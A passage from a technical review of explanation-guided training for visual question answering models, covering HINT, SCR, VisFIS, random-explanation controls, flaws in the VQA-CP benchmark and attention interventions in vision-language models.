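| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UpDn | 39.49 | 45.21 | 11.96 | 42.98 |
| UpDn, attention weights trained on human maps | 39.37 | 43.02 | 11.89 | 45.00 |
| UpDn with HINT | 46.73 | 67.27 | 10.61 | 45.88 |

HINT gained seven points overall, and UpDn improved slightly on VQA v2, from 62.85% to 63.38%. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that the model was right for the right reasons. But most of the seven-point gain came from yes/no questions, and accuracy on number questions fell slightly, even though looking at the right objects should help with counting.

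### Why training the attention weights was not enough

The middle row of the table shows a simpler repair, which applied the same ranking penalty to the attention weights instead of the gradients and left overall accuracy unchanged. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that the attention weights come early in the network. A model can learn to put high weights on the bat, and its later layers can still compute the answer from the question without using the image. The gradient depends on every layer between the image regions and the answer, so a penalty on it affects all of them.

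They supported this with an erasure test, masking each region in turn and measuring how much the score of the model's answer changed. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.10 for attention weights and 0.48 for gradients, so the gradients were a much more faithful explanation, though far from a perfect one.

### Penalising wrong answers that use the right object

A model can also focus on the right object and still give the wrong answer. *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) gives the example of a picture of a man eating a banana. UpDn focused on the banana but answered "hot dog", which was more common in training. In 35.5% of test questions, UpDn gave a wrong answer that was more sensitive to the key object than the correct answer was.

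Their method, self-critical reasoning (SCR), has two penalties. Both use the sensitivity *S*(*a*, *v*) of an answer *a* to an object *v*, which is again a sum of gradients. The first penalty requires only that at least one object from a short list 𝓘 of probably relevant objects matter more to the correct answer *a*<sub>gt</sub> than any object outside the list:

$$L_{infl}=\min_{v_i\in\mathcal{I}}\;\sum_{v_j\notin\mathcal{I}}\max\big(S(a_{gt},v_j)-S(a_{gt},v_i),\,0\big)$$

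HINT, by contrast, tries to reproduce the full human ranking. The looser requirement allows SCR to use sources that don't rank objects. The second penalty, which HINT lacks, takes the object *v*\* that best meets the first requirement and up to five wrong answers 𝓑 that the model prefers to the correct one. It penalises those answers for being more sensitive to *v*\* than the correct answer is:

$$L_{crit}=\sum_{a\in\mathcal{B}}w(a)\big(S(a,v^*)-S(a_{gt},v^*)\big)$$

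The weight *w*(*a*) is small for a wrong answer that means nearly the same as the correct one, such as "cattle" for "cow".

UpDn scored 39.7% on VQA-CP v2. With SCR, it scored 49.2% when the object list came from human attention maps and 49.5% when it came from people's written reasons for the answers. The share of questions with an oversensitive wrong answer fell to about 20%. When Wu and Mooney instead listed objects named in the question or answer, accuracy was still 48.5%, although these lists contained on average only 57% of the objects from the written reasons. In hindsight, this was an early sign that the choice of objects hardly mattered.

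### Masking the objects that matter

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering*, used the model's own gradients to create new training examples. For a picture of a man in a green tie and the question "What color is the man's tie?", their method works as follows:

1. It picks out objects whose names are similar to the nouns in the question and answer.
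2. It scores these objects by the gradient of the correct answer and selects the top few that together account for over 65% of the total, after a transformation that makes all scores positive.
3. It masks the selected objects, in this case the tie, and keeps the rest of the image.
4. It shows the model only the selected objects. If "green" is among the model's top answers, those objects were enough, so "green" becomes a wrong answer for the masked image.
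5. It trains the model on the masked image with the new label, which amounts to "not green".

A second version masks the highest-scoring word of the question instead, leaving out opening words such as "what color".

Using both versions raised the accuracy of UpDn alone on VQA-CP v2 only from 39.68% to 41.16%. The gain was larger with LMH, an existing method that trains UpDn alongside a second model that receives only the question. LMH combines the two models' answers during training, so UpDn learns mostly from questions the second model gets wrong, and it uses only UpDn for the test. Adding the masked examples raised LMH's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 52.45% to 58.95%, a record at the time, but lowered its accuracy on VQA v2 by 1.7 points.

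The method could plausibly improve results in two ways. It uses gradients to choose which objects to mask, and training on the masked examples could make the model's answers depend more on those objects. It also repeatedly trains the model to give lower scores to answers it already scores highly, which alone could help on a benchmark where the highest-scoring answers are usually wrong.

### The same training with the wrong maps

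Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested HINT and SCR with a random-explanation control. They fine-tuned the same UpDn model with human guidance, then repeated the procedure with deliberately wrong guidance. One version inverted each human score *s* to 1 − *s*, which in the baseball example makes the crowd the most important region and the bat the least. Another gave every region a random score between 0 and 1. A third drew new random scores on every pass through the data, so that the model could not even learn to keep looking at the same wrong place.

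They also tried a penalty that uses no maps. It trains the model to give the correct answer and, at the same time, to give every possible answer a score of zero:

$$L=BCE\big(P(\mathcal{A}),\mathcal{A}_{gt}\big)+\lambda\,BCE\big(P(\mathcal{A}),\mathbf{0}\big)$$

*P*(𝒜) is the list of scores the model gives to all answers, 𝒜<sub>gt</sub> is the list of correct scores, and *BCE* (binary cross-entropy) measures how far apart two such lists are. The second term penalises the model whether it is right or wrong. For the version in the table, the team applied this loss to a fixed 1% of the training questions. The figures are percentage accuracies, averaged over five runs.

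| Training | VQA-CP v2, training questions | VQA-CP v2, test | VQA v2, validation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UpDn, no further training | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human maps | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT, inverted maps | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| HINT, random maps | 72.0 | 48.1 | 59.5 |
| HINT, new random maps every pass | 71.9 | 48.1 | 59.4 |
| SCR, human reasons | 75.9 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| SCR, inverted | 75.7 | 49.2 | 59.1 |
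| SCR, random | 70.0 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| SCR, new random scores every pass | 69.6 | 49.2 | 61.5 |
| Penalty without maps | 78.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

HINT gained 8.1 points on the VQA-CP test with human maps and 7.9 or 8.0 with wrong ones. SCR gained nine points whatever guidance it received. The differences between the versions of each method were at most 0.2 points and not statistically significant, so human guidance can't have contributed much to the overall gain.

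Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) repeated the test independently in *Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering*. HINT scored 47.50% with human maps and 47.20% with inverted ones. They also tested the object-masking version of Chen and colleagues' method with human maps as extra guidance. It scored 57.91% with the correct maps and 58.05% with inverted ones.

Han and colleagues then removed the masks from Chen and colleagues' method. After each ordinary training step, they trained the model a second time on the same unmasked image and question, but no longer counted its top answers as correct. Combined with LMH, this version scored 58.12% on VQA-CP v2, compared with 58.11% for the full method with masks. The gradient scores weren't necessary for the record result, but they may have limited the loss of accuracy on VQA v2, where the model scored 53.15% with the masks and 43.29%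 without them.

### Forgetting the prior

Shrestha and colleagues argue that all these methods work by making UpDn lose its language prior, which is its knowledge of which answers usually follow which question openings. Each method lowered accuracy on the training questions, by 10 points for HINT with human maps. Losing the prior helps on the VQA-CP test, where the usual answers have changed, but hurts on VQA v2, where they haven't.

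Selvaraju and colleagues reported a small improvement on VQA v2, which seems to conflict with this account. The discrepancy arises because they fine-tuned on the whole VQA v2 training set, including questions without maps. When Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned only on questions with maps, as they did for VQA-CP, accuracy on VQA v2 fell steadily during training.

The results for each question type are also consistent with this. In VQA-CP, the more common answer to yes/no questions is "no" in the training set and "yes" in the test set.

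| Training | Yes/no | Number | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UpDn, no further training | 41.1 | 12.0 | 47.2 |
| HINT, human maps | 65.2 | 13.8 | 47.5 |
| HINT, random maps | 66.9 | 13.8 | 46.9 |
| SCR, human reasons | 70.3 | 11.5 | 48.0 |
| SCR, random | 74.7 | 12.2 | 45.1 |
| Penalty without maps | 69.8 | 11.3 | 47.8 |

Nearly all of the gain is on yes/no questions. UpDn did worse than random guessing on these because it answered "no" too often, so even slightly weakening that tendency could correct many answers.

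Forgetting the prior may not fully explain the result, though, because a model that was merely guessing would get about half of the yes/no questions right, not 65–75%. The model may have used information from the image that the prior had previously outweighed, or it may have started to favour "yes". Han and colleagues found evidence that a model can gain by favouring answers that were rarer in training. They trained a model with LMH and gave it only the image. It scored 43.68% on the VQA-CP test, more than the 39.89% that UpDn scored with both the image and the question. Since the model didn't have the question, its advantage must have come from favouring those rarer answers. Whichever explanation is right, random maps produced the same effect.

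### What the human maps did change

SCR's total score was the same with human and random guidance, but with human guidance it scored 2.9 points higher on "other" questions and 4.4 points lower on yes/no questions. "Other" questions are harder to guess, so the human guidance may have had some value. But SCR with human guidance scored only 0.8 points higher than UpDn on these questions, and the penalty without maps produced a gain of 0.6.

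With HINT, training on human maps brought the model's heat maps somewhat closer to people's. On VQA-CP, Shrestha and colleagues measured a rank correlation with human maps of 0.01 for UpDn and 0.10 after HINT. Training on random maps instead gave about 0.05, and training on inverted maps gave 0.00. With SCR, however, the inverted version matched people better (0.06) than the one trained on human reasons (0.03).

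Shrestha and colleagues also checked, for each correct answer, whether the region that most influenced the model was among the three that people considered most relevant. This was true in 29.76% of cases for HINT and 19.78% for SCR. These figures are for the best-scoring version of each method, so even after training with human guidance, most correct answers did not depend mainly on a region that people thought important.

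Han and colleagues found a clearer benefit by including wrong answers. A model that uses the image should be right more often when it looks in the right place, so they compared how often it looked there when its answer was right and when it was wrong:

$$CGD=\frac{N_{\text{right region, right answer}}}{N_{\text{right answer}}}-\frac{N_{\text{right region, wrong answer}}}{N_{\text{wrong answer}}}$$

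This difference was 3.9 percentage points for UpDn, 10.3 for HINT with human maps, and 2.9 for HINT with inverted maps. The maps therefore affected what the model looked at, but accuracy hardly changed.

More human-looking heat maps can also make people trust a model more. Selvaraju and colleagues applied HINT to an image-captioning model and showed people its heat maps beside the original model's for the same correct captions. People found the HINT model more reasonable in 49.9% of cases and the original in 33.1%. But HINT had changed the model's score for caption quality by only 0.02 in either direction, so people trusted the HINT model more even though its captions were not much better.

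### A test that rewards the opposite answer

The team behind the random-explanation control then examined the benchmark itself with other researchers. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) point out that, because of the re-sorting, answers that are common in training tend to be rare in the test among questions with the same opening, and vice versa. A method can therefore score well by reversing the answer preferences it learned in training.

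They demonstrated this with a program that uses only the opening words of the question and ignores the image. It counts how often each answer follows those words in training, then guesses each answer with probability proportional to the inverse of its count. If "no" was correct 80 times and "yes" 20 times, the inverses are 1/80 and 1/20, so the program says "yes" four times out of five.

They also tested two changes to UpDn. One replaces the model's top answer with its second-ranked one. The other pairs each question with a random image during training and penalises the model for still giving the correct answer a high score. They set aside 8,000 of the VQA-CP training questions to measure in-distribution accuracy.

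| Method | Held-out training questions | VQA-CP v2 test, all | Yes/no | Number | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UpDn | 64.73 | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 |
| Inverted guessing | 24.35 | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 |
| UpDn, top answer struck out | 30.90 | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 |
| UpDn, random-image penalty | 54.24 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 |

On yes/no and number questions, the guessing program beat every published method in the comparison. Discarding UpDn's top answer also raised its overall test score, even though doing so makes the model useless on ordinary questions.

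VQA-CP has no official validation set, so almost all researchers used the test set to choose their settings and decide when to stop training. If some settings push a model towards the opposite answers, tuning on the test set will select them.

Researchers also usually checked for harm by retraining the model on VQA v2, which has more balanced answers and less of a prior to reverse. The random-image penalty appeared to lower the score by only 2.7 points there, but the model trained on VQA-CP lost 10.5 points on the held-out VQA-CP questions.

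Teney and colleagues also suspect that HINT and SCR benefit from which questions have human attention maps. Those questions happen to have answers closer to those in the test set, so fine-tuning on them may leak information about the test answers. The control with random maps could not detect such a leak because it uses the same questions. However, the penalty without maps produced as large a gain with a random 1% of the questions, so a leak isn't needed to explain the results.

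They recommend judging methods on "other" questions alone and testing the same trained model on held-out training questions. With a milder random-image penalty, which requires no heat maps, and with training and testing only on "other" questions, accuracy rose from 45.96% to 47.95% on the test set and fell from 59.14% to 56.89% on the held-out questions. The test improvement is believable but small.

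### Where the four steps broke down

HINT improved accuracy on the test set, but the control showed that this gain didn't depend on teaching the model to look in the right place. The same is true of SCR and of Chen and colleagues' method, whose VQA-CP score didn't change when the masks were removed.

The earlier steps are better supported. The gradient maps were at least partly faithful, and penalising a model for relying on the wrong regions is a repair that follows directly from them. Inspecting the maps added less, because simpler tests had already revealed the language prior.

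Correct maps might still help, despite the control's result. On VQA-CP, a model can gain more by reversing its answers than by examining the image, so the benefit of looking in the right place might not show in the scores. The models may also have lacked the information they were supposed to look at. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) found that in its experiments on another dataset, GQA, the detected objects contained everything relevant for only 30% of the training questions.

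## Explanation training that passes the random control

HINT and SCR gained as much from random maps as from human ones, so it was still unclear whether any method could benefit from the maps being correct. *VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) introduced a method that raises accuracy with correct guidance and lowers it with random guidance. But much of its gain comes from hiding parts of the image during training, which doesn't require explaining the model.

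### Four added objectives

The method, Visual Feature Importance Supervision (VisFIS), needs to know which detected objects matter to each answer. If a question asks about the colour of a man's tie, the tie is important and everything else is unimportant. VisFIS makes two partial copies of each image *x*: *x*<sub>e</sub>, which shows only the important objects, and *x*<sub>u</sub>, which shows only the unimportant ones. It then adds four objectives to ordinary training:

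1. Sufficiency: the model should give the correct answer *y* from the important objects alone.
2. Uncertainty: the model should consider all answers equally likely when it receives only the unimportant objects.
3. Invariance: an explanation of the model should give the unimportant objects scores of zero.
4. Alignment: the explanation should resemble the relevance marks.

$$\begin{aligned}L_{suff}&=CE\big(f(x_e),\,y\big)\\L_{unc}&=D_{KL}\big(U\,\|\,f(x_u)\big)\\L_{inv}&=\|\tilde e_u\|_1\\L_{align}&=-\cos(e,\tilde e)\end{aligned}$$

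Here *f* is the model's distribution over answers, *CE* is cross-entropy (the usual penalty for a wrong answer), and *U* gives every answer the same probability. The vector *e* holds the relevance marks, *ẽ* holds the model's own importance scores, and *ẽ*<sub>u</sub> is the part of *ẽ* for unimportant objects. The total training loss is a weighted sum of these four terms and the ordinary loss.

Only the invariance and alignment objectives use an explanation of the model, which is the gradient of the correct answer with respect to each object, as in HINT. The sufficiency and uncertainty objectives just change the model's input.

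The method hides an object by replacing every number that represents it with −1. The replacement value matters, much as the baseline does for integrated gradients. When the team combined sufficiency with alignment, accuracy on development data was 70.67% with −1s and 68.55% with zeros.

### Results with correct and random marks

Ying and colleagues trained UpDn, the model used with HINT and SCR, on three datasets. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes, and the program that made them supplies the exact outlines of the relevant objects. GQA has photographs, and a program wrote the questions from lists of the objects in each one, so it can also identify the relevant objects. VQA-HAT uses the attention maps that Das and colleagues collected, and is the only one of the three where the guidance records what people looked at.

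For each dataset, the team grouped questions by their opening words, then randomly assigned 80% of each group to either the in-distribution or the out-of-distribution set and the remaining 20% to the other. They avoided two problems with earlier work on VQA-CP by choosing settings on separate in-distribution data and by using only "other" questions for their main VQA-HAT results. The table gives in-distribution accuracy followed by out-of-distribution accuracy, both in per cent.

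| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 71.37 / 36.80 | 51.82 / 31.80 | 37.53 / 28.76 |
| Random masking, no marks | 71.72 / 39.08 | 51.59 / 31.65 | 37.99 / 29.34 |
| HINT | 71.32 / 37.96 | 51.38 / 31.99 | 36.93 / 27.38 |
| SCR | 71.48 / 37.31 | 51.54 / 31.61 | 37.24 / 28.26 |
| VisFIS | 72.82 / 43.78 | 54.81 / 34.88 | 38.75 / 31.21 |
| VisFIS, random marks | 69.70 / 33.28 | 49.82 / 29.93 | 37.16 / 27.51 |

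VisFIS did best on all three datasets, but it did worse than ordinary training when given random marks. It therefore clearly passes the random control, which HINT and SCR failed. In-distribution accuracy also rose, so VisFIS can't have worked merely by weakening the model's language prior.

On CLEVR-XAI, the 10.5-point gap between correct and random marks overstates the benefit of correct marks. Training with random marks often hides the object the question is about but still teaches the model to give the right answer, which in effect trains it to guess. Random masking, which hides a different random set of objects each time, is a fairer baseline, and VisFIS beat it by 4.7 points.

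The gain also depends on how the questions are randomly divided. VisFIS beat ordinary training by 7.0 points on the main CLEVR-XAI split, but by only 2.4 to 3.4 points on three repeats of the random division. With LXMERT, a stronger model, VisFIS raised out-of-distribution accuracy from 73.76% to 74.83%, compared with 74.56% for HINT.

### Where the gain came from

Ying and colleagues also trained UpDn on CLEVR-XAI with some of the objectives left out.

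| Objectives added | Uses relevance marks | Uses an explanation of the model | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | No | 36.80 | – |
| Random masking | No | No | 39.08 | 2.28 |
| Uncertainty | Yes | No | 38.34 | 1.54 |
| Sufficiency | Yes | No | 40.91 | 4.11 |
| Sufficiency and uncertainty | Yes | No | 41.54 | 4.74 |
| Invariance | Yes | Yes | 38.88 | 2.08 |
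| Alignment | Yes | Yes | 41.61 | 4.81 |
| All four | Yes | Yes | 43.78 | 6.98 |

Training on the important objects alone added 4.1 points, and random masking achieved more than half of that gain. The sufficiency and uncertainty objectives together produced about two thirds of the full gain without using any explanation of the model. The other two objectives added the last 2.2 points.

Alignment did slightly better than sufficiency when each was the only addition, so explanations had some use. The team then gave random marks to one objective at a time and correct marks to the other three. Accuracy fell to 36.70% with random marks for sufficiency, 39.58% for alignment and 41.87% for uncertainty, but rose slightly to 44.20% for invariance. Alignment is therefore the only objective that both uses an explanation and clearly needs correct marks.

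Even there, the useful information came from the marks. Nobody inspected the heat maps to find out what the model was doing wrong, and the method applies the same correction to every question, whether or not the model takes a shortcut on it.

The gradients that worked best in training were not very faithful either. Ying and colleagues measured faithfulness with two erasure scores, where *ŷ* is the model's answer, *x*<sub>top</sub> keeps only the objects the explanation ranks highest, and *x*<sub>rest</sub> removes them:

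$$Suff=f(x)_{\hat y}-f(x_{top})_{\hat y},\qquad Comp=f(x)_{\hat y}-f(x_{rest})_{\hat y}$$

A faithful explanation should have a low first score and a high second one. On GQA, the gradients used by VisFIS scored 15.6 and 3.0 percentage points, while hiding one object at a time scored −3.3 and 9.3. VisFIS trained with gradients and still gained three points on GQA. Penalising an unfaithful explanation can apparently improve a model, perhaps because the penalty changes the network in useful ways that the explanation does not describe.

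### Human-looking explanations and correct answers

HINT was based on the idea that a model whose heat maps resemble people's should be more accurate. Across UpDn models trained on CLEVR-XAI, the correlation between accuracy and this resemblance was only 0.14 (±0.19). The full VisFIS model outperformed the ordinary model even though its rank correlation with the relevance marks was lower (0.23 versus 0.29).

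For individual answers, the relationship between accuracy and how well an explanation matched the marks depended on the explanation's faithfulness. Ying and colleagues grouped about four million predictions by the erasure scores of their explanations. Among the most faithful explanations, the answer was correct about 90% of the time for those that matched the marks best and about 12.5% of the time for those that matched worst. Among unfaithful explanations, the match with the marks had almost no relationship with accuracy.

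Ying and colleagues suggest that VisFIS works by making faithful explanations more plausible. They acknowledge that these trends aren't necessarily causal, and an easy question could well produce both a correct answer and a sensible explanation. For debugging, a more secure conclusion is that a heat map highlighting the right object is no reason to trust an answer unless the map has passed a test of faithfulness.

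The team also tried to measure directly whether models were right for the right reasons. They scored each model's accuracy when given only the important objects, the stability of its answers when unimportant objects changed, and its confidence when given only unimportant objects. VisFIS improved all three scores. But random masking raised the accuracy score from 48.8 to 73.6, close to VisFIS's 76.7, and did slightly better than VisFIS on stability.

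These scores were poor predictors of accuracy on new kinds of data. The team fitted statistical models to the results of 90 trained networks and used them to predict the out-of-distribution accuracy of 10 others. Predictions based on in-distribution accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with the real values. Adding the "right reason" scores lowered the correlation slightly to 0.852, whereas adding the networks' average confidence raised it to 0.907.

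### When the relevant object is missing

VisFIS, like HINT and SCR, depends on the object detector, which often misses or misidentifies objects. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, by Daniel Reich and Tanja Schultz, examines these errors. If the detector mistakes a cow for a horse, a training method that rewards attention to the cow's location will teach the model to answer "cow" when its input represents a horse.

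The usual way of choosing relevant objects adds to the problem because it counts any detected object that overlaps enough with the right place. It selected an average of 5.4 objects per question, but only 2.6 of them also matched in content.

Reich and Schultz represented each object in the input by its name, attributes and position, which let them correct wrong names and add missing objects. They made these corrections only during training and tested every model on the detector's uncorrected output. They reported separate results for the roughly one quarter of test questions where the detector had found everything relevant. The next table gives UpDn's out-of-distribution accuracy on GQA.

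| Method | All questions, ordinary training input | All questions, corrected training input | Complete questions, ordinary training input | Complete questions, corrected training input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.18 | 45.40 | 55.92 | 62.54 |
| Aligned attention weights | 42.30 | 46.84 | 55.25 | 66.17 |
| HINT | 41.77 | 46.47 | 54.83 | 64.17 |
| SCR | 42.89 | 46.63 | 56.13 | 64.34 |
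| VisFIS | 44.06 | 48.67 | 57.60 | 68.84 |

Correcting the input helped even without guidance about where to look, and it made that guidance more useful. On all questions, VisFIS added 0.9 points with the ordinary input and 3.3 with the corrected input. On the complete questions, it added 1.7 and 6.3 points, respectively. With the corrected input, training the attention weights also helped, although Selvaraju and colleagues had found it ineffective.

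The paper does not report a random-explanation control, so it doesn't establish that correct guidance caused these gains. Its nearest substitute compares two kinds of guidance on the corrected input. On complete questions, VisFIS scored 66.40% when the marks were based on overlap alone and 68.84% when the content also had to match, so more accurate marks made some difference. For HINT and SCR the difference was less than a point, so their improvements of under two points may not have required accurate marks.

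The results for LXMERT are less encouraging. With the ordinary input, VisFIS lowered the model's out-of-distribution accuracy from 51.79% to 47.43%. With the corrected input, VisFIS raised it slightly, from 52.69% to 53.27%, while HINT lowered it and SCR made almost no difference.

On VQA-HAT, correcting the input brought no consistent benefit. UpDn scored 25.65% out of distribution with corrected input alone and 24.87% with VisFIS added. The annotations available for correcting these images cover only 80 kinds of object, and many of the questions require common sense as well as the right object. So the evidence for this kind of training is stronger for program-generated questions than for questions written by people.

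### Right answers without the right objects

Out-of-distribution tests may also fail to reward a model for using the image properly. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, start from the principle that a correct answer should require both good reasoning and good grounding, which means relying on the relevant parts of the image:

$$\text{Answer}\rightarrow\text{Reasoning}\wedge\text{Grounding}$$

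If a test required good grounding, a model could hardly ever answer correctly while relying on the wrong objects. The four out-of-distribution tests checked included VQA-CP v2 and two splits from the VisFIS work. On the large GQA split, UpDn answered 44.60% of the questions correctly, but only 14.94% correctly with good grounding, so about two thirds of its correct answers lacked good grounding. Some of these were lucky guesses on yes/no questions, but even on questions that ask for a name or attribute, just over half of the correct answers lacked good grounding.

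This helps explain why accuracy and grounding often changed independently in earlier experiments. It also means that VisFIS's accuracy gains on these splits are not by themselves evidence that the model used the image better.

Reich and Schultz then made a test that is harder to pass without the image. They took about 16,000 GQA questions whose answer is the name of an object, such as "cat". They kept each question but replaced the object in the model's input with others of the same kind, such as a dog or a bird, which produced 156,000 new examples. UpDn's accuracy fell from 40.09% on the original questions to 16.27% on the altered ones.

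After retraining on corrected input, UpDn scored 64.36% on the altered questions. Three other models also rose, from 14–21% to 59–64%. These gains are far larger than any attributed to heat maps, and they required no explanation of the model and no change to the training answers. However, the test alters objects much as the training corrects them, by writing a new name into the input. The retrained models may have learned to rely on such clean descriptions, which a real detector doesn't always supply.

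### Training on written reasons

For questions without images, people can write why an answer is correct, and a model can learn to produce such reasons along with its answers. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022) tested this on six small language models, the largest with 774 million parameters. One task was CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. For "Where would you get a dog if you do not have one?", the written reason is that a pet store sells animals.

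In the training data, certain words appeared unusually often in correct options, with "fountain" the most extreme case. The team therefore put together 372 hard test questions in which such words pointed to a wrong option. If training on reasons made the model rely less on these words, its accuracy on these questions should rise.

Explanation training rarely passed the random control. T5-base, a model with 220 million parameters, gained 3.7 points on the hard questions after training on 1,000 examples, but other changes were about the size of the statistical error. With the full 7,598 examples, explanation training tended to make the smaller models and both T5 models more dependent on the shortcut. Larger models generally benefited more than smaller ones in the same family.

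The kind of reason also affected accuracy. The next table shows the change from each kind for BART-large, a 400-million-parameter model, after training on 1,000 examples.

| Written reasons used in training | Change on all questions | Change on hard questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why the correct option is right | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| Why it is right and the others are wrong | −2.3 | −1.7 |
| Why the others are wrong | −4.1 | −3.7 |

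Reasons that compare all the options taught the model less than reasons that defend one. Length doesn't explain the difference, because accuracy still fell when Ross and colleagues shortened the longer reasons. They suggest that reasons may help more when they stay close to the topic of the correct answer.

They ran a random-explanation control only on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. With 1,000 examples, the original explanations raised BART-large's accuracy on hard cases by 2.0 points, while explanations shuffled between examples lowered it by 2.5. So the content of the explanations mattered on that task, but this doesn't establish that it produced the small gains on CommonsenseQA.

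*Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues* (Ludan, Meng and colleagues, 2023) found larger benefits under more artificial conditions. They trained the largest GPT-3 model, now obsolete, on 1,000 examples in which a planted cue, such as a long input or a plural first noun, perfectly predicted the label. Their models wrote the explanation before the answer, whereas those of Ross and colleagues wrote it afterwards. All four tasks had two possible labels, so the results apply to question answering only by analogy. The table gives accuracy on test data without the planted pattern, averaged over four cues.

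| Task | No cue in training, answers only | No cue in training, with reasons | Cue in training, answers only | Cue in training, with reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is a claim true? | 84.2 | 85.0 | 69.1 | 79.1 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 91.6 | 89.2 | 71.4 | 84.4 |
| Which sentence makes more sense? | 97.0 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 91.7 |
| Is a post offensive? | 79.0 | 75.0 | 67.9 | 70.4 |

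Training on reasons helped most where the model had relied heavily on the cue. On the first task, it cut the correlation between the cue and the model's answers from 0.540 to 0.232. On the third task, the model had hardly used the cue, and training on reasons did not help. When there was no cue, training on reasons lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks. Smaller models lost more accuracy, with an average drop of 13.2 points for the smallest GPT-3 model and 1.75 for the largest.

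For the first two tasks, the team replaced each reason with one written for another example that had the same label. These irrelevant reasons still raised accuracy by 2.85 points, compared with 10.25 for the original reasons, so roughly a quarter of the gain did not depend on the reason being relevant.

Reasons written by GPT-3 also helped. It wrote them from the correct labels, starting from ten human examples, and the gains were 8.3 and 10.1 points, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human reasons. Ludan and colleagues don't claim that any of these texts faithfully describe the model. The texts provide extra information about the task, which may be why they can help even though a model's own stated reasons often omit what influenced it.

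The planted cues were also much stronger than most natural shortcuts. When the team varied the strength of one cue on the second task, training on reasons outperformed ordinary training only when the cue's correlation with the label exceeded about 0.8.

### Language priors in current models

Unlike UpDn, current vision-language models process the whole image as a sequence of tokens alongside the question, and they have learned from far more data, but they still rely on language priors. Singla and colleagues tested eleven models on four versions of the questions about each image in their benchmark. Every model did worst on the version whose text was written to reveal as little as possible, and open models' scores dropped the most.

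*Seeing is Believing* (2026) examines questions about images that contradict common sense, which are designed to defeat language priors, and finds that models can still answer over 15% of the items in existing benchmarks without the image. Sometimes the wording gives a hint, as when a question asks what is "unusual" about the colour of a rose. Other questions have no firm commonsense answer, such as the colour of a dragon fruit's flesh, which can be red or white. In other cases the supposedly surprising answer already matched the model's prior. One safeguard is to analyse separately the questions a model gets wrong without the image. *HumanVQA* does this in one of its analyses, which left between 317 and 498 of its 960 questions, depending on the model.

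### Redirecting attention to the image

In these models, each layer assigns attention weights that determine how much information it takes from each earlier token. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, measured how Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, divided its attention between image and text. For each kind of token *m*, they compared the average attention per token with the average over the whole input:

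$$RAPT_m=\frac{\text{average attention to a token of kind }m}{\text{average attention to any token}}$$

At the start, this ratio was 2.70 for text and 0.34 for the image. The team then trained the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards success, on four tasks such as crossing a frozen lake without falling into holes. The model also improved by up to about 11 percentage points on simple questions about what it saw, such as how many holes there were. Training on expert demonstrations did not have this effect.

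To find the source of the gain, they trained small classifiers to predict the answers from the model's internal activity. On the frozen lake task, the classifiers' accuracy on the output of the vision component stayed between 65.6% and 68.9% throughout training, while their accuracy on a middle layer of the language component rose from 80.6% to 91.7%. The gain seemed to come from better use of information the vision component already provided.

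The attention ratio for the image rose only from 0.340 to 0.358, a small change for such a large claim, so Zhang and colleagues tested the claim directly. They added a fixed bonus to the attention that later layers of the untrained model gave to the image, which recovered part of the gain without any training. This is good evidence that attention can play a causal role, and the repair follows directly from what they measured. However, they chose the size of the bonus by trying many values, not by deriving it from the explanation.

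Other results suggest that attention is a less dependable guide. *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (Xi, Tian and colleagues, 2026) replaced some of the learned attention weights with random noise, and on most datasets the models did about as well as before or better. This test is close to a random-explanation control for attention, and its results suggest that many of the learned weights contribute little. If an intervention that moves attention to the image improves performance, the improvement could come partly from disrupting a poor attention pattern, so the intervention needs to be compared with an equally large random change.

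*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) identified the parts of an image that prompt a model's usual answer, and stopped the model from attending to them while it wrote its response. As a control, it blocked the same number of image tokens at random, excluding both these misleading parts and the parts that supported the correct answer. Blocking the misleading parts worked better than blocking random tokens on all five tasks in both models tested. The model needed to pay less attention to part of the image, so a general instruction to look harder would not have addressed the problem.

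*VAttnPO* (2026), which uses attention to guide reinforcement learning, also has evidence that attention can identify which words matter. It selected the words in a model's written reasoning that attended most to the relevant part of the image, blocked later words from using them, and measured how much less likely the model's original answer became. The effect was about one standard deviation larger than for randomly chosen words, and 0.85 larger than for words at similar positions in the text. This supports using attention to find important words, but it doesn't show that training on these attention scores improves a model for the same reason.

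Attention maps by themselves are weaker evidence. *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* (2025) shows maps from before and after an adjustment that moves attention towards meaningful regions. Because the method changes attention directly, the maps should look more sensible whether or not the answers improve.

Training can also shift attention without targeting it. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) trains LLaVA-1.5 7B, an older model, on examples chosen, without measuring attention, for how much information the image contributes. Afterwards, attention to the image was higher in every layer and the model was less affected by misleading text, while its accuracy on ordinary questions was similar. The higher attention may have caused the improvement or merely accompanied it.

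## Preferences for a letter or a position, traced inside language models

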